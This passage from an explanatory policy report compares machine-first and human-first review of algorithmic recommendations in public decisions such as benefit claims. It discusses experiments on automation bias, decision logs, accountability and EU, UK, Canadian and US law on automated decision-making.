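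Showing the higher score raised an applicant's chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers can rule out an effect larger than about one percentage point. But the university admitted only about 4 per cent of the applicants on whom the models disagreed, so even one point would mean roughly a quarter more admissions among them. The choice of model therefore did not dominate decisions, but it could still have had an effect large enough to matter to applicants. Estimates for demographic groups, including ethnic minorities and students whose parents had not been to university, were also small and not statistically significant.

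The experiment also can't show whether the models passed on past discrimination. Both learned from the university's earlier decisions, so any bias in those decisions could have affected both scores, and comparing the two would not reveal it. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, whereas a benefits official who sees "refuse" may feel more pressure to comply.

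### Does judging first keep a machine's bias out?

None of these experiments tested the order of judgement. The Dutch participants, the personnel and banking professionals, and the admissions officers all saw the machine's assessment together with the case, so the results can't show which order treats people more equally.

In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) asked 1,096 people recruited online to predict how likely each of 50 defendants was to break the terms of pretrial release. Everyone made their own prediction before any risk score was shown. Some participants never saw a score, some always saw one and could revise their prediction, and others saw one only for certain defendants.

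In Noti and Chen's experiment, people who always saw the risk score after making their own prediction made more accurate final predictions than people who never saw it. Their average accuracy was 0.770, compared with 0.719, where 1 would be perfect. But their predictions also showed more disparity between racial groups (0.152 compared with 0.094 on one measure), although the risk model used neither race nor gender. Some of that difference may be chance, but it suggests that judging first doesn't reliably stop a machine's advice from making outcomes less equal. Nobody saw the score before judging, so the experiment can't show whether machine-first review would have produced a larger or smaller disparity.

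In one private recruitment agency, the results were most equal when people looked at the machine's suggestions first. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) compared how often suitably qualified men and women were selected in nearly 59,000 candidate searches at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Recruiters first see a list of candidates that an AI recommends. They can look through it or skip it before searching a CV database themselves.

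Recruiters who skipped the AI's list produced fairer selections than the AI did alone. The fairest selections came from recruiters who examined the list and then searched for more candidates. This may be because they started with some suggestions but still had to look for people the AI had missed. An official who only confirms or modifies a recommendation does not have to search further.

Recruiters chose when to use the AI's list, often based on the industry and how difficult the job seemed, so differences between the jobs may explain the result. No recruiters searched first and then saw the list. The database also hid candidates' names, photographs and gender, which made it harder for recruiters to act on a stereotype, whereas a benefits official can usually see the claimant's name.

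### When two separate judgements reduce bias

An agency can also collect the official's and the machine's judgements separately and combine them. Choudhary et al. (2023), in *Human-AI ensembles*, argue that this can be useful even when neither is clearly more accurate. Keppeler, Borchert and colleagues (2025), in *How ensembling AI and public managers improves decision-making*, applied the idea to public hiring. They used public managers' and an AI's assessments of 695 real job candidates, and examined differences by gender and ethnicity. An earlier preprint of the study reported 2,000 candidates.

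Their results suggest that combining the two assessments may reduce ethnic bias, though the researchers call this analysis exploratory. The study compared managers, the AI and the combination. It didn't test whether managers would have been less biased after seeing the AI's assessment and revising their own, so it supports combining separate judgements more than it supports a human-first order in which the official has the last word.

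Whether combining helps depends on how the two biases differ. Suppose an official and a machine each score job candidates out of 100, and bias means the number of points by which they underrate minority candidates compared with equally qualified others. If the agency averages the two scores:

Combined bias = (official's bias + machine's bias) ÷ 2

| Official's bias | Machine's bias | Combined bias |
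|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | −4 | 1 |

If the official and the machine both underrate minority candidates by 6 points, averaging their scores leaves the bias unchanged. If the machine is unbiased, averaging halves the official's bias, but the agency would treat candidates more equally by using the machine's score alone. The average is fairer than either score alone only if the two biases are opposite and roughly similar in size, as in the last row, where the machine overrates minority candidates by 4 points.

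A machine that learned from an agency's hiring decisions is likely to share the bias of the agency's officials. An official and the machine can then make the same mistake even if neither sees the other's answer. Having the official judge first would help the agency detect this, because it records the official's judgement before the machine can influence it.

Shared bias is also a problem if the agency sends only disagreements to an adjudicator. Suppose the official and the machine each wrongly refuse 10 of 100 eligible minority claimants. If their errors are unrelated, they will both refuse about one claimant, and the adjudicator will see the 18 or so whom only one of them refused. But if they share a bias and refuse the same 10 people, the adjudicator will see none of them. To find this kind of discrimination, the agency has to check some of the refusals on which the official and the machine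 agree.

Officials also have to be willing to use the machine's judgement. In a second experiment by Keppeler and colleagues, 538 public managers gave an AI's advice the same weight as a person's. When the researchers reminded them that discrimination in hiring is unlawful, they seemed to give the AI's advice more weight. Such a reminder could make a prejudiced official more open to correction, but it could also make her rely more on a machine with the same bias.

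## Who answers for the decision, and what record does each order leave?

If the council wrongly refuses the baker's housing benefit, he can ask it to explain why, and a tribunal or an auditor can judge the explanation. Accountability means that the council answers to a body that can impose consequences, such as ordering it to pay the baker or stop using its system.

No one person can explain the whole refusal. The official can explain how she read the file, and her manager can explain why she had only twelve minutes for it. Whoever bought the system should be able to explain why the council accepted one that can't read scanned letters. If the appeal is heard three months later, the official may have decided more than 2,000 other claims, so what she can honestly explain will depend largely on what she and the system recorded at the time.

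### Two records of the same refusal

Suppose the official wrongly refuses the claim under both orders. These invented logs show what the council would have on file. The first comes from machine-first review:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 10:02 | Official opens the claim. System displays "Refuse: second adult on credit record" |
| 10:05 | Official confirms the recommendation |
| 10:05 | Council sends a refusal citing "undeclared second income" |

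The other comes from a human-first order:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 10:02 | Official opens the claim. System hides its recommendation |
| 10:09 | Official enters "pay". Reason: brother left in March, landlord's letter, page 14 |
| 10:09 | System displays "Refuse: second adult on credit record" |
| 10:11 | Official changes to "refuse". Reason: credit record lists brother at the address |
| 10:11 | Council sends a refusal citing "undeclared second income" |

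A tribunal can tell from the machine-first log that the official took three minutes and agreed with the system, but not whether she missed the landlord's letter, read it and doubted it, or never looked at the file. If the tribunal asks her, she will probably have to work out what she must have been thinking.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop* that one reason to involve people is that they can explain their decisions, which many algorithms can't do satisfactorily. But unless the person understands the basis for the machine's recommendation, her explanation is little more than a rationalisation after the fact. They cite a study by Martin and Waldman in which people considered a legal decision less legitimate the more AI was involved. An official's signature could therefore make the refusal seem more legitimate to the baker even if the official's explanation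 is wrong.

With the human-first log, the tribunal can find the mistake quickly. The official had the right answer and the evidence for it, but she abandoned that answer two minutes after seeing the recommendation. The tribunal can ask her why she gave the credit record more weight than the letter, and ask the council why the system displayed that record without its date.

An auditor can do the same across many claims. Suppose officials decide 1,000 claims, and their provisional judgements differ from the machine's recommendation in 150. They switch to the machine's answer in 60 of these and keep their own in the other 90. The auditor can check in those 60 files how often the official was right before she switched. If officials reached the same final decisions under machine-first review, the log would contain 910 confirmations and 90 overrides. The 60 claims would be among the 910 confirmations,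 and the auditor could not identify them even by reading every file.

Some officials would notice their own mistakes on a second look, so a switch doesn't prove that the machine caused it. The council could estimate how often officials switch on their own by asking them to reconsider a few claims without a recommendation. The 850 claims on which the official and the machine agreed from the start are harder to interpret, because officials may have learned to expect the machine's answer.

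### What officials might write instead

The human-first log is useful only if officials enter what they really think. An official in a hurry could enter "refuse" after four seconds to make the recommendation appear, and only then start reading. This would be worse than having no provisional judgement on file, because the council could present it to a tribunal as proof that a person had considered the claim independently. Recording the time of each entry would expose judgements made within seconds, but not a guess by an official who had left the file open while doing other work.

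An official who judges first could also fit her reasons to the recommendation she expects. If she knows that the system usually recommends refusal when a credit record lists a second adult, she can give household income as a reason to refuse and avoid a disagreement. Her note would then look like independent support for the recommendation, even though she wrote it to match what she predicted.

Officials have most reason to do this if managers use disagreement to judge their performance. A precedent comes from Poland, where employment offices used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a guide from the European Data Protection Supervisor, reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny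 from above. A human-first log would show such managers more disagreements, because it also records those that an official later withdrew.

If managers can't see how often officials disagree with the machine, they may miss an official who regularly disagrees only when the claimant has a foreign name, and who should have to explain why. It is better to measure how often an official's disagreements turn out to be right than just to count them. If the council checks 20 of them and finds that she was right in 15, her high disagreement rate is a reason to examine the system. Checking takes more work than counting, and it isn't possible for decisions without an agreed right answer.

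### The cost of disagreeing

Agencies can discourage officials from disagreeing with a machine by requiring reasons only when they override it. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which immigration action its staff should consider next. Privacy International, a campaign group that obtained documents about the tool, reports that officials must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and that they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The immigration law site EIN, citing the Guardian, adds that rejecting a recommendation involves ticking boxes as well as writing an explanation.

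The Home Office's account, recorded in a decision notice from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, is that a member of staff considers each recommendation, that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting them, and that IPIC is "not an automated decision-making tool". This is compatible with Privacy International's description, since rejecting a recommendation can take more work than accepting it even if nobody sets a target.

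Explaining overrides leaves less time for other claims. Suppose a benefits official has eight hours to decide forty claims, or twelve minutes each, and an override takes five extra minutes to explain. If she disagrees with the machine on eight claims, her explanations take forty minutes, enough time to decide three other claims. Her easiest way to catch up is to confirm the recommendations she only slightly doubts.

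The documents about IPIC describe its design but don't establish how often officials accept recommendations they doubt. Extra steps for disagreeing also don't always prevent disagreement. Child-protection screeners in Allegheny County, for example, were less likely to follow wrong scores even when an override required a supervisor's approval. Requiring more paperwork to disagree than to agree probably pushes officials towards agreement, but it's unclear how far.

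Agencies also have good reason to ask officials to explain overrides. The Kentucky judges who departed from a recommended default did so more harshly for Black defendants, and a written reason for each departure might have made this easier to detect. But a biased official can also accept a harsh recommendation too readily, and a rule that covers only overrides never requires her to explain that.

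If officials had to give reasons for both choices, agreeing would take about as much effort as disagreeing. But at two minutes per explanation, an official who accepts the machine's output 32 times a day would spend more than an hour a day explaining why. She might also just copy the machine's reason, so that "second adult on credit record" appeared twice in the baker's file. Requiring her to cite something in the file other than the machine's output would work better, because looking for it could lead her to page 14.

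When the official judges first, she writes her reason before she knows whether the machine agrees, so paperwork can push her towards its answer only after she sees the recommendation. If she then has to justify keeping "pay" but can switch to "refuse" with one click, the council has restored the one-sided rule. If she has to justify only switching, she has another reason to stick to her first answer, which was already a problem for the veterinary radiologists. The council can avoid both problems by asking for a sentence of explanation whenever her first answer differs from the machine's, whichever she finally chooses.

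### Responsibility without control

A complete log can still attach an official's name to a mistake she had little chance of avoiding. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, defines quasi-automation as including people only as a rubber stamp in an otherwise fully automated system. In one of his examples, border police search passengers whom an algorithm has picked out from airline bookings and social media data. The officers can in theory ignore its suggestions, but Wagner considers this very unlikely, partly because the police also use the searches to check whether the algorithm works. He bases this example on conversations with people who know the field rather than on measurements.

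Wagner argues that an officer who searches the wrong person is personally liable, while the software's developers are not. He traces this to "binary liability", the assumption that either a person or a machine must be at fault. Safeguards written for fully automated decisions may therefore not apply once a person has clicked "confirm", even though the machine effectively made the decision.

Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation. The last column applies them to the human-first order.

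| Criterion | Sign of quasi-automation | Effect of judging first |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The official has little time for each decision | None, and she may need more time |
| Qualifications | She lacks the skills for the task | None |
| Liability | She carries heavy blame if the system fails | Could increase it, by documenting her mistakes |
| Support | She gets little help with demanding work | None |
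| Adaptation | She must adapt to the system | Depends on the software |
| Information | She can't see everything relevant | None, unless she also gets the full file |
| Agency | She rarely changes the machine's answer | Makes her influence easier to measure |

Changing the order does little for an official who lacks time or training. Wagner cites an estimate that EU border guards have an average of twelve seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. A guard who had to record a provisional judgement in that time could hardly write more than "yes" or "no".

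The agency criterion is hard to apply under machine-first review. Wagner treats very rare disagreement with the algorithm as a strong sign that a person lacks real influence. But, as with RisCanvi's agreement rate, it could also mean that the official would have reached the same answers alone.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how the person at the end of such a process can take the blame when an automated system fails, even though she may have had only limited control over what happened. Blaming her protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

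Elish's main historical case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, as Elish acknowledges, but the designers had given them misleading information and the managers had ignored recurring problems with a clogged filter.

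The baker's official could be in a similar position. The council chose a system that couldn't read scans and set the target of forty claims a day, but her name is on the refusal. The human-first log could make her easier to blame, since it proves she had read the landlord's letter. It could also help her, because it proves she was going to pay the claim until the system displayed an out-of-date record. A tribunal can weigh this fairly only if the council also records what the system couldn't read, how much work the official had that day and who approved the system.

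Blame can also shift onto the machine. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) call it "agency laundering" when someone obscures their own moral responsibility by having a technology act and letting it deter others from demanding an account. A council does this if it tells the baker that "the system" refused him. If it blames a careless official instead, it creates a moral crumple zone. Either way, nobody asks the managers who chose the system and set the workload to answer for the refusal. Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can shield agencies in this way.

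Adding a person to make up for a machine's weakness can fail because each affects how the other works. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers see that an algorithm handles unusual cases badly and that people are flexible, so they add a person. But this creates a new system with its own faults. The person may defer to the machine, lose skills she no longer practises, or slow the machine down without correcting it.

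One of their examples is the collision of the destroyer USS John McCain in 2017, which killed ten sailors. The captain had switched an error-prone navigation system to manual mode, not knowing that this removed safeguards. Steering control then moved between stations without the crew realising, partly because the on-screen notice was small. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide and later bought a modified version of the system for its other destroyers.

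The trap also applies to the human-first order. Adding a provisional human judgement can correct some of the machine's errors, but it also leads to token entries, makes officials reluctant to revise their judgements and gives managers a new way to monitor staff. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop (2025)* similarly finds that such arrangements can fail in ways the person often cannot control.

Crootof and colleagues therefore want policymakers to decide what the person's job is, and different jobs can favour different orders. If the official's job is to catch errors, it is valuable for her to judge the case before she sees the recommendation. If her job is to explain the machine's recommendation to the claimant, she needs to study it closely, and a note of her own earlier opinion helps less. If her job is to take responsibility, she needs the power, information, judgement and time to make the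 final decision, whichever order the council uses. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many people are in the loop only to show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation.

### The case for a machine-first record

Machine-first review also has advantages for accountability. If officials mostly confirm what the system recommends, the council can give the same reason for the same facts, so two claimants with identical incomes won't receive different explanations because one official writes at length and another writes only "over limit". Avola, the Dutch benefits software, produces fuller explanations than many hurried officials would write.

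An auditor can also rerun a system, but she can't rerun an official, who may decide the same file differently the second time. If she changes the date of the baker's credit record and the recommendation changes from "refuse" to "pay", she has found out why the system recommended refusal. She can then search for every other claim with the same problem and have the council reopen them all.

The auditor could run these tests under a human-first order too, since the machine still assesses every claim, but under machine-first review they explain more of the final decisions. If 95 per cent of decisions follow the system, an audit of its rules covers nearly all of them, but if officials depart from it in a quarter of claims, the auditor also has to examine the officials. Following the system this closely is a disadvantage if nobody carries out the audit, because a fault in the system then carries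 through to the final decision for nearly every claimant whose assessment it affects.

An official's independence can also work against a legitimate policy. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the policymaker who introduces an algorithm from the official who makes the final decisions. The official may have different values or lack information about what the policymaker wants. Using a standard machine-learning dataset, the paper shows that she can significantly affect the results even if she can change only a limited number of recommendations. *Automation Rights* (Lobel, 2024) goes further and questions the impulse to require a human in the loop at all, given the evidence that automation works well in many fields, including public administration.

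A human-first order makes such departures easier to see but doesn't prevent them. Twelve officials might each give a landlord's letter a different weight, but a manager could notice this from their written reasons and issue guidance. Under machine-first review, the differences might never arise, or they might affect how readily each official clicks "confirm" and stay hidden because there would be no written reasons to compare.

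The advantages of machine-first review also depend on officials staying alert enough to catch the system's mistakes. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports from his own research that people came to rely more over time on systems that gave direct answers, and that this reliance made even obvious errors harder for them to detect. An official may therefore be formally responsible for catching errors that her daily work has made her less able to notice.

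### Explaining the model and explaining the decision

An agency can be open about how its model works without disclosing how the model influenced a particular decision. The Catalan audit of RisCanvi published the points that the formulas assign, so a prisoner who knows the answers staff entered can check how the software reached some of his ratings. He still can't find out whether the official would have rated him differently without the software.

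The baker would learn from an explanation of the model that the system compares addresses in credit records with the names on a claim. He would learn from an explanation of its influence that the official first decided to pay, then changed her mind after the system recommended refusal because of a credit record. He would then know to send proof that the record was out of date. With only the refusal letter, he might spend weeks gathering payslips to prove that he has no second income.

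Under machine-first review, the council could tell him that the official saw a recommendation and confirmed it, but not what difference the recommendation made. A randomised comparison like the one in Dane County could measure the average influence of recommendations, but could not determine whether an individual defendant's bail would have been different without one.

Some agencies may not even disclose that there was a recommendation. In a statement published by Privacy International, Jeremy Bloom, a solicitor for people challenging decisions that involved IPIC, complains that Home Office records lack detail when officials use it, and that officials sometimes accept its recommendations without giving reasons. His account is one-sided because he represents the challengers, but publishing a description of the algorithm would not supply the detail and reasons he says are missing. Whether people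 have a legal right to such an explanation is a separate question.

Disclosing influence has drawbacks too. An official who knows that the claimant will read her first opinion may write it more carefully, or so cautiously that it reveals nothing. Disclosure would also give the baker only part of an explanation if the council wouldn't say why the system had recommended refusal.

Even an honest provisional judgement can mislead if a machine prepared the file. Suppose the system can't read the landlord's letter and leaves it out of its summary of the baker's claim. The official reads the summary, enters "refuse" and then sees that the machine's judgement is also "refuse". The log contains two matching judgements that look independent, but both depend on the same omission. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, proposes that for important decisions a system should record which documents it used,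 which it found but excluded, and which it cut short. The proposal is untested, and in the baker's case the record would also have to list documents the system received but could not read.

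## What does the law require, and what can the affected person challenge?

The baker's legal position depends mainly on how much the machine influenced the refusal. None of the main laws in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada or the United States requires public officials to judge a case before they see a machine's answer. Some require only that a person can intervene, and others that a person is genuinely involved. The order matters indirectly, because it affects whether the council can prove that involvement and whether the baker can disprove it.

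### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts automated decisions. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, the article applies when a decision about an individual is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing housing benefit has a legal effect, but a benefits office can still automate refusals if a law authorises this and protects claimants' interests. A separate EU directive sets a similar rule for the police and for carrying out criminal sentences, so decisions about prison leave would usually fall under that directive instead of the GDPR.

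The word "solely" creates the loophole behind Wagner's quasi-automation, because the council can claim that a person decided. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, token human involvement is not enough. The person involved should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

The EU's highest court (the CJEU) dealt with a related loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. After a bank refused someone a loan, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and the bank had made the decision. But the Court noted that a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", as quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender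 "draws strongly" on it.

Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's main reason, which was that treating the score as only a preparatory step would create "a risk of circumventing" Article 22 and leave a gap in people's protection. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

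A council that buys risk scores from an outside company therefore can't assume that its officials' signatures keep the scores outside Article 22. But the Court didn't say how often officials must follow a score before they "draw strongly" on it. It also didn't consider someone who had recorded her own view before seeing the score, so the ruling doesn't require either order of judgement.

Article 22 could still change. The European Commission proposed amending it in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that a compromise text discussed by EU governments appears to drop that change. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that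 by June 2026 the package's AI rules had reached a provisional agreement, while its data protection rules were proceeding separately.

### The right to know how the score works

In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered what people can learn about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the CJEU's summary, an Austrian court had already ruled that Dun & Bradstreet failed to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". It was still unclear what the company had to disclose in practice.

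The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it applied, but does not have to hand over the algorithm. If trade secrets prevent disclosure, a court or regulator can examine the material in private, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The Court added that telling someone how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough. The baker could then learn that the system would have recommended payment if the credit record had not listed his brother.

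Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that this ruling builds on SCHUFA, which had left the extent of the right open. The GDPR guarantees information about the logic at least for decisions that Article 22 covers. If an official judges the claim herself, the council can argue that the article doesn't apply. The baker could therefore have a weaker claim to an explanation of the system when a human-first order works well than when the official rubber-stamps the system's output.

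### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The EU AI Act avoids that difficulty because its duties also cover systems that only advise an official. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used by police and courts or used by public authorities to assess benefit claims. But the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Avola might therefore fall outside the Act, even though its advice is automated processing under the GDPR.

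The main high-risk duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as benefits and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the duties were originally due to apply.

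Public bodies may have even longer for systems they already use. If a high-risk system is in service before its new date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the baker's council introduced its system in 2025 and made no significant changes to the design, it could wait until that deadline to comply.

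The amended Article 14 of the EU AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires providers, the organisations that supply AI systems, to make effective human oversight possible. The people responsible for oversight must be able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system. The article also requires that they be enabled to "remain aware" of automation bias.

Article 14's awareness requirement is modest. A provider might try to meet it with a warning in the manual, but the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were warned and still followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one. Hiding the recommendation until the official has entered her own view would be a stronger measure, which Article 14 permits but doesn't require.

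The article is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. An agency can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. They have nothing to verify until the system finds a match, so the machine goes first under this rule. "Separately" suggests that the second person shouldn't just endorse the first one's answer, but both can know what the machine concluded. EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate.

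*Article 26* in the Commission's text requires agencies that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Agencies may organise their staff as they choose to carry out the oversight measures that the provider specifies, so a council could itself decide that officials should judge first. It must also follow the provider's instructions, which could be a problem if they assume that officials see the recommendation immediately.

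The Act's rules on which systems count as high-risk may favour the human-first order. Under Article 6, a system in a listed use is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only improves the result of a completed human activity. A second opinion shown after the official has finished her assessment seems to fit this description. But the exemption never covers systems that profile people, which means automatically evaluating things such as their behaviour or economic situation, as most risk scores do.

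The baker's system, which compares a claim with a credit record, would be harder to classify. According to a Commission presentation in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the provider has to document why the system qualifies for the exemption, and authorities can overrule the provider. If the system's second opinion often changes officials' decisions, the provider would find it difficult to argue that the system poses no significant risk.

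The European Commission's *Article 86* comes closest to giving the baker the explanation he needs. It covers most high-risk systems. When an agency makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of one, people who believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. An official's involvement doesn't remove this right, so it could cover decisions that the system influenced but didn't make.

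AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects the right in Article 86 to have limited practical impact, since it applies only to high-risk systems and the GDPR contains a similar right. It also has no practical effect yet because, according to the Commission's presentation, no system is subject to Article 86 while the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed, even though the article can formally apply during that time.

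### Meaningful involvement in the UK

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Public bodies now have more freedom to automate decisions, but they must let people learn about such decisions, comment on them, obtain human intervention and contest them. Wiggin's *Automated decision-making* notes that strict limits remain for sensitive information, which includes the health data in many disability claims.

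A similar rule applies when police forces and other authorities process data for law enforcement. In its current form, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), from the Data Protection Act, requires anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful to consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. A custody officer who always followed a risk score could therefore be present throughout without being meaningfully involved. This rule covers only adverse decisions, while the general rule also covers favourable ones.

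The UK regulator, the ICO, published draft guidance on the new rules on 31 March 2026. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that the ICO describes the rules as a shift from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards". The ICO's *What is ADM?* gives the example of a premium based on a risk score, which is an automated decision unless someone is meaningfully involved. The final guidance was due later in 2026, with a statutory code to follow, according to Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*.

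Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean* explains the test for employers. A person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. A monthly audit of automatic refusals would fail this test, but an official could meet it whether they judge before or after the algorithm. However, a draft ICO impact assessment (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

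### Rules for agencies in Canada and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has governed federal departments since 2019 and covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. Departments complete a questionnaire that gives each system an impact level from I to IV. At levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision but may read the machine's recommendation first. Departments must also explain decisions to the people affected and tell them how to challenge the result.

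In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. This is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. Agencies must provide human oversight and, where appropriate, timely human review and a chance to appeal. They had a year to introduce these safeguards. The memorandum doesn't specify whether the official or the system should judge first. An agency that had officials judge first might argue that the output was no longer a principal basis for its decisions, so the safeguards didn't apply.

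A 2025 Virginia law requires a human to make decisions on bail, sentencing and parole, among other criminal justice decisions, and allows any legal objection to an AI recommendation. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a risk score at sentencing but not to let it determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence, but the court did not require them to identify those factors before seeing the score.

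### Is the decision still based on the score?

Suppose the baker's council adopts a human-first order and argues that its decisions no longer depend on the system. An official reads the file, records a reasoned judgement and has the power to keep it. The council says that her decision therefore isn't solely automated, and that she can't have drawn strongly on a recommendation she hadn't seen. The strength of this argument depends on what happens after she sees the recommendation.

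The council's case is strongest when the system agrees with her. Suppose she overlooks the landlord's letter and enters "refuse", and the system then recommends refusal too. The baker would probably have received the same decision without the system. Article 22 is unlikely to apply, and under UK law her recorded reasons are good evidence of meaningful involvement.

The baker could still challenge that evidence if she had entered "refuse" within seconds or relied on a machine-written summary that left out the letter. He could also argue that the system's agreement discouraged her from checking again.

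This last point matters for the AI Act's right to an explanation. Article 86 applies to decisions taken "on the basis of" a system's output, without saying how much influence the output must have. The better reading is that the baker can ask for an explanation even if the council argues that the system only confirmed the official's judgement and so had no influence. The council would lose little by explaining that the official judged first and the system agreed, and if it refused, the baker could not check whether that was true.

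The council's argument is much weaker when the recommendation changes her mind. If she enters "pay", sees "refuse" and switches, the output caused the refusal, so Article 86 should apply once the refusal has practical effect. The switch alone doesn't make the decision solely automated, because she may have weighed the credit record against the letter and honestly, if wrongly, found the record more convincing. Under SCHUFA, a court would also look at what usually happens when officials disagree with the system.

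The percentage of recommendations that officials follow would not answer this. Suppose two councils each receive 100 recommendations to refuse and end up refusing 96 claims:

| | Council A | Council B |
|---|---|---|
| Official had already entered "refuse" | 92 | 40 |
| Official entered "pay", then switched to "refuse" | 4 | 56 |
| Official entered "pay" and kept it | 4 | 4 |

In both councils, a recommendation to refuse leads to refusal "in almost all cases". But when Council A's officials disagreed with the system, they switched to its recommendation in 4 of 8 cases, while Council B's officials switched in 56 of 60. Council B therefore appears to draw strongly on the system, even though its officials always judge first. Council A couldn't prove this difference if its officials saw the recommendation before judging. Even when officials judge first, a court would need to check that their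 early judgements were genuine.

Alternatively, if the official enters "pay" and the system recommends refusal, the council might automatically refer the claim to an adjudicator. The referral can affect the claimant separately from the final decision. A two-day delay probably wouldn't be legally significant, but stopping the baker's payments for three months could be, especially if he fell behind on his rent. Wiggin reports that the ICO proposes a broad meaning for "decision", so the UK rules might cover the referral even if the council calls it an administrative step.

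If the adjudicator then judges the file without seeing either answer, the system has caused a second look but has not influenced her conclusion, so the final decision is unlikely to be solely automated. If she opens the claim under the heading "possible undeclared income", she may be drawing on the system. In both cases, anyone honestly explaining the system's role would have to mention that it caused the referral.

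### What the baker could ask for

The baker can make several requests, though some depend on the country and on when the AI Act starts to apply to the council's system. The table is for a council that keeps the two kinds of log described in the previous section.

| Request | Machine-first review | Human-first order |
|---|---|---|
| Was a system involved? | The council can answer | The council can answer |
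| What did the official think before seeing its output? | No record | Her provisional judgement and reasons |
| Did the output change her decision? | Usually impossible to tell | Visible if she switched |
| Why did the system recommend refusal? | Stronger GDPR claim if officials nearly always follow it | Weaker GDPR claim if they often disagree |
| Can someone correct the credit record? | Yes, if it is inaccurate | Yes, if it is inaccurate |

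The baker could probably obtain most of the provisional judgement. The GDPR gives people the right to access their personal data, and in *Nowak* (2017) the CJEU held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data. The comment "Brother left in March, landlord's letter, page 14" is similarly about the baker and his household.

An earlier CJEU ruling, however, suggests that the council could withhold part of the note. In *YS and Others* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits asked to see internal notes that officials had written before the decisions. The Court held that the facts about the applicants were personal data but the legal analysis was not. The council might therefore have to disclose what the official wrote about the brother, but not a paragraph on how to interpret the income rules. The word "pay" is harder to classify, since it is both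 an assessment of the baker's claim and a legal conclusion. The council might also have to remove information about the brother to protect his privacy.

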